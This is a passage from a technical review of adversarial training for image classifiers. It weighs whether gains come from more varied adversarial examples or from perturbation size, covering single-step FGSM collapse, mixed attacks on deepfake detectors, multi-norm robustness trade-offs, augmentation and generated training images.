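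In this attack each particle comes from a different image, so the repulsion acts across the dataset. *Particle-based Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization* (Nguyen-Duc, Le and colleagues, 2022) instead places several particles in the ball around one image. It moves them by Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a general method for making a set of particles approximate a distribution. Unlike the tanh-Gaussian, the particles can cover separate peaks. The paper reports that this method outperformed PGD training, TRADES and ADT on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. But the model trains on several examples per image, so their number could contribute to the improvement as well as their variety.

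Repulsion also depends heavily on the kernel width. PGD examples are already about 1.56 apart. If K = exp(−d²/(2h²)) with a width h of 0.3, the kernel's value at that distance is about one millionth, so the particles hardly affect each other. A particle method with such a narrow kernel would behave much like independent restarts.

*Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization for Knowledge Distillation* (2023) uses SVGD to train a student model to imitate a teacher. The particles explore the teacher's decision boundaries, and the student learns to match those boundaries.

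### One budget for the whole dataset

Unlike ADT, Wasserstein robustness gives each image only one adversarial example, but lets the size of the perturbation vary across the dataset. The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one must move to turn it into the other. An attacker with a Wasserstein budget can therefore move some images a long way and others hardly at all, as long as the average stays within the limit. *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* (2022) combines the two ideas by also sampling SVGD particles around each image.

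*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) replaces the hard edge of the ball with a penalty on distance. The same penalty applies to every image and rises steeply beyond ε. Training weakens the penalty when its average over a batch is below the budget, which lets later perturbations grow, and strengthens it when the average is above the budget.

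Under AutoAttack, the method raised a CIFAR-10 WideResNet's accuracy from 52.12% to 52.98% over PGD training and from 53.82% to 54.45% over TRADES. The researchers also checked whether larger perturbations explained the gain, a control that the work on vulnerability-aware budgets lacked. By the end of training, the largest change per image averaged 0.034 instead of 0.031. Ordinary PGD training with a budget of 0.034 raised a smaller network's accuracy under PGD attack from 46.0% to 46.7%, while the new method reached 48.9%.

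Bui and colleagues suggest that the examples become more diverse, but their measurements provide little evidence of this. No pixel value could change by more than 0.0341, or 1.1 times the budget, so if the largest change averaged 0.034, it must have been nearly the same for every image. The softer edge may have improved the search without making the examples more diverse.

A method from 2025 does divide the budget unevenly. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the root mean square of the perturbation sizes and set each image's share in proportion to its gradient:

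εᵢ = ε · ‖gᵢ‖₁ / √( average of ‖gⱼ‖₁² over all images )

where gᵢ is the gradient of the attack's loss for image i. With ε = 8 and two images whose gradient norms are 1 and 3, the budgets are 3.6 and 10.7. Images that the model already gets wrong have a gradient of zero under this loss, so the attack spends nothing on them.

Bai and colleagues used this attack to fine-tune five published CIFAR-10 models for up to 20 epochs. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of all five against attacks with a shared budget, by 1.2 to 9.7 points. Accuracy under ordinary 20-step PGD rose by two to three points for the two models trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three trained with extra images. The fine-tuning used only the original CIFAR-10 images, which may explain the losses.

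Even the gains under ordinary PGD are uncertain. One of the five models has 70.62% accuracy under Bai and colleagues' PGD attack but only 67.31% on RobustBench, and this 3.31-point difference is larger than any of the gains. Bai and colleagues also did not fine-tune the same models with ordinary TRADES for the same number of epochs, so the improvement could come from the additional training.

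## Single-step training: variation or smaller changes?

Adversarial distributional training makes examples more varied with a more elaborate search. Fast adversarial training instead cuts the search to a single gradient step, and often fails unless that step starts from a random point. The random start makes the examples for each image more varied, but it also makes the perturbations smaller. Researchers disagree about which of these effects prevents the failure. (Budgets and step sizes are in units of 1/255.)

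### The one-step attack and its collapse

The one-step attack is FGSM, which computes

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) )

The result is usually a corner of the ball, and the same weights always give the same corner. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, a longer search could not find a point with higher loss than this corner.

Training on single-step examples works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at ε = 8. Around epoch 23, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point had pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95. Within an epoch, the cosine dropped to 0.05, so a single step could no longer find the worst points. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020),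 in *Fast is better than free*, call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

A collapsed model can resist a long step but fail against a shorter one in the same direction. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested an FGSM-trained model at several budgets. It classified 91.33% of images correctly under FGSM at ε = 5, but only 38.17% at ε = 3. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at every budget they tried.

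### What a random start changes

Wong and colleagues start at a random point η in the ball, take one step of size α and clip the result back to the ball:

δ = Π( η + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) )

With α = ε = 8, a random start raised accuracy under PGD attack from 0.00% to 44.01%. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training, which reached 50.69%. Starting from the perturbation used on the previous batch of images gave 42.37%, so the start doesn't have to be random.

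Wong and colleagues suggested that plain FGSM fails because its examples lack diversity. FGSM changes each value by −ε, 0 or ε, so the model never trains on changes in between. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed model tend to lie between the centre and the edge of the ball, while those against a robust model tend to lie near the edge.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the random start also shortens the perturbation. In units of ε, the random start changes each pixel value by an amount uniform between −1 and 1. If the gradient is positive, a step of size 1 brings the total change to between 0 and 2, and clipping reduces anything above 1 to 1. The final change is therefore exactly 1 half the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1.

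In units of ε, each value of the perturbation has a mean square of ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = ⅔, so its root mean square is 0.82. Its mean is ¾, so its variance is ⅔ − 9/16 = 5/48. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, or 5/24, which gives a root mean square difference of 0.46. For an image with d values, the perturbation therefore has a typical length of 0.82 ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM, and two draws are about 0.46 ε√d apart. This assumes that the sign of the gradient doesn't depend on the start. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the distance between draws is 0.79, about half of what Dong and colleagues measured between PGD examples.

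The mean of ¾ also matters because it measures how far the attack pushes each value in the gradient's direction. If the loss is close to linear, it rises in proportion to this push. The table gives the same calculation for four of Wong and colleagues' training runs. Lengths and distances are in units of ε√d, and the push is in units of ε.

| Training attack | Length | Distance between draws | Push | PGD accuracy |
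|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random start, step ε | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00% |
| Random start, step ε | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 1.25ε | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 2ε | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00% |

A step of 2ε pushes every value past the edge of the allowed range, wherever it starts, so clipping returns the perturbation to a corner and undoes the effect of the random start. The two runs that didn't fail used perturbations that were both smaller and more varied than plain FGSM's, so either difference could explain their success. Of those two, the run with larger, less varied perturbations produced the more robust model.

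### The case for smaller changes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to rule out diversity as the explanation with two experiments. In the first, they moved every PGD training example to a corner of the ball, which removed all in-between values. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the in-between values are evidently unnecessary. But the ball has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and PGD can find different ones for the same image, so the examples may still have been varied.

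The second experiment used FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness. Its perturbations are 0.875 times the full length, close to the 0.89 for a random start with step 1.25ε, and the push is almost the same. With length and push matched, variety made hardly any difference. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 was 45.35% with the shorter step and 45.60% with the random start, a difference within the variation between runs.

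However, both of these runs used early stopping, which saves the model before it collapses. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training in the same paper worked only up to ε = 6. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, it worked up to ε = 9, where the typical change per value is about 8.0. Plain FGSM already fails at ε = 7, where its perturbations are shorter, so length alone can't explain why random starts prevented a collapse. They may help by varying the examples or by changing where the gradient is measured each time.

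The protection is also temporary and depends on the network. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. When Teymourian and colleagues trained with random starts at ε = 8 for 30 epochs, a small network kept 47.16% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while a WideResNet fell to 0.06%.

### A step length for each image

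Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) changed the length of the step without adding noise. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, give their rule as

k* = the smallest k between 0 and 1 for which the model misclassifies x + kδ

where δ is the full FGSM step. The model then trains on x + k*δ. In practice, the method tries a few fractions of the step. Suppose ε = 8 and it tries 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the model is wrong at 4 and 6 but right at 8, as can happen after a collapse, it trains on the image at 4. Plain FGSM would use the one at 8 and miss the problem.

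The method makes perturbations shorter on average and more varied in length across the dataset, but a given model still produces only one example per image. Its success therefore doesn't support the idea that random variation within an image is necessary. It fits the size explanation better, though the chosen length also has to fool the model. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) tuned the method for every budget and dataset, and it still collapsed in some settings. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that the method could benefit from a larger training budget, but that its models were less robust than those from a method that keeps the loss closer to linear.

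Varying the perturbation length from image to image doesn't prevent a collapse by itself. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained on a one-step version of DeepFool, which uses an estimate of each image's distance to the decision boundary. This training collapsed too, and afterwards the perturbations were too short to be effective.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) suggests that images with large gradients need shorter steps. Training only on these images, with ε = 12 and steps of 15 or 18, reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero, while training only on images with small gradients did not cause this collapse. The paper's method, ATAS, therefore shortens the step for images whose recent gradients have been large.

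### More noise and no clipping

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also removed the clipping from random-start FGSM. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked up to ε = 11 instead of 8. With a step of ε, removing the clipping increases the typical length of the perturbations from 0.82 to 1.15, so smaller ones can't explain the improvement.

de Jorge and colleagues go further with Noise-FGSM (N-FGSM). It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each value, takes a step of ε from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the result to the ball. A single value can change by up to 3ε, or 24 at the usual budget. The next table gives the same three measures as before, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values.

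| Noise and clipping, step ε | Length | Distance between draws | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to ε, clipped | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Noise up to 2ε, clipped | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Noise up to ε, not clipped | 1.15 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Noise up to 2ε, not clipped (N-FGSM) | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1 |

N-FGSM's perturbations are much longer than plain FGSM's, yet it avoided collapse in the main experiments, even at large budgets. De Jorge and colleagues present this as evidence against the size explanation. The two methods' gradient steps are exactly the same length, so size still wouldn't explain the difference if one left out the noise on the grounds that only the gradient step relies on the loss being linear.

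This doesn't prove that the benefit comes from variety. Clipping lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it more as the noise increased. This may be because, as the table shows, doubling the noise with clipping weakens the push from 0.75 to 0.50, while doubling the distance between draws and leaving the length unchanged. Noise could also help by making the model's loss smoother around each image, as de Jorge and colleagues favour. As with adversarial distributional training, reusing the same noise for each image would help to separate these explanations.

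The experiments that best separate perturbation size from variety are those of Teymourian and colleagues, who used N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images from colorectal cancer research. They varied the noise and the step size independently, mainly to show that N-FGSM needs tuning.

| Noise up to | Step | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 86.04% | 0.82% |
| 2ε | ε | 74.86% | 18.84% |
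| 2ε | 0.5ε | 85.16% | 37.08% |
| 2ε | 2ε | 35.94% | 1.15% |

Without clipping, the distance between draws depends only on the noise, so the last three rows have the same variety. Among them, robustness was much higher with a shorter step. The first two rows have the same step, and more noise helped even though it made the perturbation longer. On this dataset, both a shorter gradient step and more noise made training more stable. On CIFAR-10, where N-FGSM doesn't collapse at ε = 8, halving the step weakened training and lowered PGD accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%.

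The PathMNIST figures need some caution. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.90% with the default settings in the second row, and there are no AutoAttack results for the other rows.

### SORA's adaptive steps

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the step when the loss stops being linear. It compares the slope of the loss at the two ends of the step, measured along the step's direction. The ratio of the second slope to the first, which they average over recent batches and call v, is 1 if the loss is a straight line and 0 if it has levelled off by the end of the step. The largest step for the next batch is then

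α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

with 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 8, the maximum of 16 applies whenever v is above about 0.68. If v falls to 0.5, α* is about 10, and if it falls to 0, α* is about 5. Both gradients are already part of single-step training, so the adjustment costs almost nothing.

All images share the same maximum step, α*, but SORA draws a separate step between 0 and α* for every colour value. It adds these steps to a random start and doesn't clip the result to the ε-ball. When α* is at its largest, the perturbation has a typical size of 1.29ε per colour value, two draws for the same image typically differ by 1.15ε, and the average step is ε.

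The table compares SORA with three other single-step methods on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD at the training budget. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the values for which all three gradients have the same sign.

| Method | Clean, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 16 | PGD, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 79.90% | 48.64% | 67.66% | 27.12% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 48.73% | 61.20% | 29.23% |
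| ATAS | 87.25% | 41.91% | 83.89% | 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 80.64% | 48.22% | 74.87% | 0.00% |

(For MultiGrad at ε = 8, the paper's comparison of budgets lists 43.33%, which appears in its main results as the AutoAttack figure.)

SORA had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM at both budgets, but it was no more robust at ε = 8 and two points less robust at ε = 16. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8, the two were almost equal, at 43.83% and 43.95%. MultiGrad still had 36.65% accuracy under PGD at ε = 12 but collapsed completely at ε = 16, despite using several random starts.

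At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for nearly all of training, so the adaptive rule had little effect. This left SORA with random noise, random step sizes and the same average push as N-FGSM, which may be why the two methods were equally robust. Raising SORA's maximum step from 1.5ε to 2.5ε increased PGD accuracy from 45.70% to 49.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.97% to 75.87%, much as expected from a stronger push.

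The adaptive rule mattered far more on PathMNIST, where SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. In an ablation on this dataset, removing the adaptive step lowered PGD accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random sampling of step sizes lowered it only to 45.35%, a drop well within the variation between runs.

Teymourian and colleagues nevertheless argue that noise-based methods work mainly because of variability. They call the failure epsilon overfitting, because a model trained with one fixed step length can learn to resist perturbations of that length and little else. They add that doubling the noise makes the space of possible starts 2³⁰⁷² times larger. This figure overstates the added variability, because the typical distance between two starts only doubles, and so does the length of the noise. Their ablation provides much stronger evidence for choosing the right step length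 than for randomising it.

### Preventing the collapse in other ways

Several methods avoid the collapse without random perturbations. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) kept plain FGSM training robust overall by switching to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept FGSM's full step and added GradAlign, a penalty for disagreement between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. This prevented collapse even at ε = 32, although training took about three times as long. GradAlign's training perturbations were neither smaller nor more varied than plain FGSM's, which suggests that smaller and more varied perturbations both help indirectly, by keeping the loss close enough to linear for one step to be useful.

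*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents a more recent method that also uses no noise. It attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values. Its version of FGSM adjusts the step's norm based on how concentrated the gradient is, and it prevented collapse at ε = 8 in every configuration tested.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) acts on the model's weights instead of the attack. Pan saved an FGSM-trained model every 100 batches and also kept a running average of its weights. Between two successive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged model kept 44% to 46% PGD accuracy throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of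 the robustness, so minimizing that loss did almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. The attack used for training starts each value at plus or minus 0.5ε, takes a step of ε and clips the result. By the same calculation as before, its perturbations have a typical length of 0.79 and two draws are 0.35 apart. They are therefore smaller than plain FGSM's and somewhat varied, yet half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets. With the resets, none collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The resets did not fix plain FGSM training, because its averaged weights eventually drifted too. Pan's own method avoids this with extra loss terms that keep the model's scores for the clean and attacked images close.

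## Variety from several attacks, several models and more images

The methods so far get their variety from one kind of search around a fixed set of training images. A defender can also bring in other attacks, attack other models, or train on more images. (ℓ∞ budgets in this section are in units of 1/255, while ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets are on the scale from 0 to 1.)

### Mixed attacks on deepfake detectors

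In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas ask whether more diverse adversarial training makes a model more robust. They trained five detectors, which label a face as real or fake, on examples from three attacks: FGSM, a four-step PGD, and FPBA, which also manipulates the frequencies in the image. All three attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 9.

In every adversarial training run, 80% of the images were unchanged and 20% were adversarial. When a run used several attacks or surrogate models, they shared the 20% equally, so the number of adversarial examples stayed fixed while the variety of sources changed. But the strength of the examples varied with the attack. Against a detector without adversarial training, PGD succeeded on 99.6% of images, FPBA on 85.8% and FGSM on 71.7%.

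The test images came from attacks on the original detectors, before adversarial training. The results therefore measure how well a retrained detector resists stored attack images. An attacker who targeted the retrained detector itself might do much better.

The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the three attacks. "Same model" means the attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the detector. The last two columns use test images from a different collection of videos than the one the detectors trained on.

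| Adversarial training | Same model | Other model | Same model, new dataset | Other model, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

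Mixing the attacks seems to help a lot within the original dataset, but the test uses the same three attacks, so the mixed runs included training on all of them and the PGD run on only one. PGD succeeded against PGD-trained detectors only about 0.1% of the time, and nearly all their errors came from the other two attacks.

The gain from several surrogates has the same weakness, because the surrogates in the test had also supplied the training examples, and no run left any of them out of training. Averaged over the three single-attack runs, using several surrogates lowered the success of examples made on other models from 38.5% to 21.8%, but hardly changed it for examples made on the same architecture (26.8% to 26.4%).

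Variety also has a drawback when the number of examples is fixed, because each combination of attack and surrogate supplies fewer of them. With three attacks and five surrogates, each combination supplies only about 1.3% of the training images. This may be why adding surrogates to the three-attack mixture raised the same-model success rate from 1.1% to 5.2%.

### An attack left out of training

Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. They compare the results with those from training on all three, but this mostly measures the benefit of training on the attack used in the test. It is fairer to compare them with results from training on only one of the same two attacks. The single-attack figures below average the paper's results for the five detectors, all in the same-model case.

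| Unseen attack | Success after training on both others | Success after training on one |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.7% | 50.6% (FGSM), 52.3% (FPBA) |
| FGSM | 29.7% | 31.1% (PGD), 32.1% (FPBA) |
| FPBA | 35.7% | 29.5% (PGD), 43.4% (FGSM) |

The first row is the best evidence in the paper that diversity helps. Detectors trained on a mixture of FGSM and FPBA resisted PGD far better than detectors trained on either alone, even though the total number of adversarial examples was the same. Mixing attacks had little effect against unseen FGSM. Against unseen FPBA, replacing half the PGD examples with FGSM ones made the detectors worse, perhaps because FGSM is similar to PGD but weaker.

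None of this carried over to the second dataset. In the same-model case, training on two of the attacks raised the success rate of the unseen third, from 45.5% to 64.1% for FPBA, from 48.4% to 55.5% for FGSM and from 65.1% to 68.1% for PGD. The most diverse training also left the detectors slightly more vulnerable on this dataset than no adversarial training did, although the paper describes its effect as a modest reduction.

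These cross-dataset figures need careful interpretation. The detector has only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The measure also seems to count images that the detector would have got wrong without an attack, and the new dataset probably has many of those.

The paper's second measure, the attack mitigation rate, is the relative reduction in attack success, and it sometimes contradicts the first. FPBA training lowered average success on the new dataset from 53.0% to 47.5%, yet its mitigation rate is −4.4%. A negative average can result from averaging relative reductions, even when average success falls. If success falls from 90% to 60% on one detector and rises from 20% to 30% on another, average success falls from 55% to 45%, but the average relative reduction is −8%.

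### Rotating attacks on CIFAR

In *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?*, Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues (2025) train image classifiers with several attacks. Their method rotates the attacks through the image classes and moves to stronger attacks as training goes on. At the end of each phase, it matches the most vulnerable classes with the attacks that raise their loss most. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for an attack budget of 8.

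| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.89% | 51.68% | 48.32% |
| TRADES | 84.58% | 55.53% | 52.02% |
| ADT | 83.63% | 50.51% | 45.98% |
| Customized Adversarial Training | 94.04% | 68.47% | 21.68% |
| Rotating attacks | 91.15% | 68.71% | 55.74% |

The gain of 7.4 points over standard training is large, and clean accuracy also rose. On CIFAR-100, however, the same method gained only 1.0 point under AutoAttack, from 24.90% to 25.93%. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was also 13 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with a gap of about three points for standard training, so PGD is a poor test of its weaknesses.

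The improvement can't all be attributed to the variety of attacks, because the method also changes their strength and decides which classes receive which attack. A run with one attack on the same schedule would have helped to separate these effects. Khamaiseh and colleagues did add attacks one at a time on CIFAR-100. The Carlini–Wagner attack and a version of PGD with momentum each improved clean and robust accuracy, while FGSM lowered both, so an extra attack apparently has to be strong as well as different to help.

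Their table also includes two methods from earlier sections. The result for Customized Adversarial Training, the method with softened labels, suggests that its high accuracy under PGD mostly did not reflect real robustness. ADT is presumably adversarial distributional training, which here did worse than standard training under AutoAttack. Khamaiseh and colleagues trained the ADT model with the original code and recommended settings, but their table doesn't show which version of ADT they used.

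### When one kind of robustness costs another

The attacks in these experiments search for similar kinds of change. A defender may also want to withstand changes that an ℓ∞ budget doesn't allow, such as a large change to a few pixels. A budget on the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes, can allow them. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attack can change twelve colour values from 0 to 1 if it leaves the rest unchanged.

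In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that robustness to one type of change can rule out robustness to another. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1, with one strong feature that usually equals the class label and d weak features. Each weak feature is mostly noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

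With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the weak features sum to about 300 for class +1, give or take 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack that lowers every feature by 0.06 moves the sum to about −300 and reverses the answer, but it barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by only 2.

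A model that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands the ℓ∞ attack and fails against the ℓ1 attack, and a model that relies on the weak features does the opposite. A model that combines the features can't withstand both attacks either. After the ℓ∞ attack, the strong feature of a class +1 image still points to +1, but its weak features point to −1. A class −1 image looks exactly the same after the ℓ1 attack. Any prediction is wrong for one of the two images, so the model's average error over the two attacks is at least one half.

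Real images may not behave this way, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. They combined the attacks in two ways, training either on the examples from both attacks for each image or only on the one with the higher loss.

| Trained on | ℓ∞ accuracy | ℓ1 accuracy | Accuracy against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
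| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both examples | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| The worse example | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The last column shows the percentage of images classified correctly under every attack of both types. If there were no trade-off, one model could match both specialists and reach 66.2% on this measure. The best joint model fell 5.1 points short and did worse than each specialist on that specialist's own type of attack. Training on twice as many examples gave no advantage over training on only the worse example for each image, though with 1,000 test images the difference between the two joint models could be due to chance.

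The shortfall was larger on MNIST with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, where the best joint model reached 52.4% against a possible 71.8%. Gradient masking was part of the reason. The joint model learned to ignore small pixel values, which blocks ℓ∞ changes but also leaves the ℓ1 and ℓ2 searches with no gradient to follow. As a result, the model trained on weak ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples.

A model trained on two types of change can be more vulnerable to a blend of them than to either type alone. A CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ changes and on small rotations and shifts had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one type for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could use part of each budget at once.

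### How far joint training has come

Joint training takes less computation than it did in 2019. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that use one attack type per update instead of running them all, choosing it at random or choosing the one against which the model is currently weakest. The paper still treats the trade-off as inherent.

The most useful recent figures come from *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which compares ways of updating a network's weights. It reports specialists and joint models side by side, with budgets of 8 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. These are the results for a PreActResNet-18, a small network, trained with the usual optimiser.

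| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| ℓ2 | 87.58% | 25.91% | 65.53% | 25.00% | 20.52% |
| ℓ1 | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

The joint model is 5.4 points short of the 45.81% that would be possible without a trade-off. The gap was about the same in 2019, but this comparison is only rough because the budgets and networks differ. The gap was 7.4 points for a large WideResNet trained with the newer Muon optimiser and under two points for two vision transformers, but the transformers were much less robust overall.

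Nearly all of the joint model's loss in accuracy was against ℓ∞ attacks, where it dropped five points. It almost matched the ℓ1 specialist, and it came within a point of the ℓ2 specialist without training on any ℓ2 examples. The mixture raised accuracy against all three attacks from 20.52% for the best specialist to 40.37%, so it is worthwhile for someone who wants robustness to all three, but not for someone who cares only about the standard ℓ∞ test.

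*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) also improves on earlier joint methods, by sending each image through a weighted mixture of networks that have different strengths. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy against all three types was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two other joint methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, its accuracy was 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%.

The joint CIFAR-10 models of Tramèr and Boneh reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they had enough capacity to fit both kinds of example. But they didn't generalize well to new images. Training on a wider variety of images might help with this more than training on a wider variety of attacks.

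### Separating diversity from difficulty

Data augmentation varies images with the least computation, by randomly cropping, rotating or recolouring each picture before the attack. For years, augmentations beyond simple flips and crops did little to improve adversarial training. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, suspected that researchers had confused how hard an augmentation makes the images with how diverse it makes them.

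They define hardness with a model trained on unaugmented images. It is the model's robust accuracy on ordinary test images divided by its robust accuracy on augmented ones. If an augmentation lowers robust accuracy from 50% to 40%, its hardness is 1.25. They then varied diversity in three ways while keeping hardness about the same:

- Type: each image received one transformation from a pool, and the pool grew from one transformation to ten of equal hardness.
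- Position: a blanked-out square or a crop either stayed in one place throughout training or moved at random.
- Strength: the transformation had either a fixed strength or a random one with the same average.

A larger pool raised both clean and robust accuracy at all three levels of hardness tested. Random positions helped at almost every level, often a great deal. Random strength raised clean accuracy for nearly every transformation but clearly improved robustness for only three. Increasing hardness generally raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy up to a point, after which both fell.

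Most experiments on varied adversarial examples lack this kind of control. It measures robustness at the end of training, when robust overfitting matters most. In robust overfitting, a model keeps improving on attacked training images while its robustness on test images declines. With ordinary flips and crops, a PreActResNet-18 peaked at 48.21% accuracy under AutoAttack and ended training at 42.46%.

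A random transformation gives the model a new version of an image in every epoch, while a fixed one repeats the same version. More diversity in these experiments therefore also means more distinct images in the same number of training steps. In adversarial training, however, PGD already produces a new perturbation each time the model returns to an image.

Li and Spratling used these findings to design a more diverse augmentation scheme with carefully tuned hardness. It raised peak robust accuracy from 48.21% to 50.74% and final robust accuracy from 42.46% to 49.99%. Clean accuracy at the peak rose from 82.50% to 83.96%. On a WideResNet, peak robust accuracy rose from 53.42% to 55.83%, and on SVHN a PreActResNet-18 gained seven points.

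Diversity accounts for only part of these gains, since the search for good settings also improved hardness. A narrower test replaced the scheme's new crop, which varies both what it removes and where it puts the remainder, with a separately tuned conventional crop. The version with the new, more diverse crop was still better by 0.6 points.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found a similar pattern on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. When each augmentation was tested alone, only changing the contrast improved robustness. Three others clearly lowered it, but adding them to a pool of augmentations applied at random made the pool more effective.

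### Generated images

Image generators can supply pictures that aren't in the training set. RobustBench lists several versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, trained with and without such pictures. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.14% without extra data, 64.20% with one million generated images and 66.10% with 100 million. With 50 million images from a better generator, it reached 70.69%. The models come from different papers with different training recipes, so the images don't explain the whole rise.

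The next table shows that small networks benefit too, and compares these gains with those from other kinds of variety. The rows for generated images use Li and Spratling's baseline, so they compare models from different papers. The last row shows accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and the others show AutoAttack results.

| What became more varied | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | PreActResNet-18 | 48.21% → 50.74% |
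| Images, with 1 million generated | PreActResNet-18 | 48.21% → 56.66% |
| Images, with 100 million generated | PreActResNet-18 | 48.21% → 58.50% |
| Attacks within an ℓ∞ budget | WideResNet-34 | 48.32% → 55.74% |
| Attacks, with ℓ1 added to ℓ∞ | PreActResNet-18 | 45.81% → 40.84% |

New images evidently help more than new perturbations of the old ones. Generated images added eight to ten points on the small network. The rotating attacks gained almost as much on CIFAR-10 but only one point on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-10 result looks unusual. The learned distributions of Dong and colleagues gained at most 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, and less than one when the baseline was well tuned.

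Longer training is unlikely to be the main reason. Training longer on the original images causes robust overfitting, so the extra steps help only if there is something new to learn from.

### The current record and its limits

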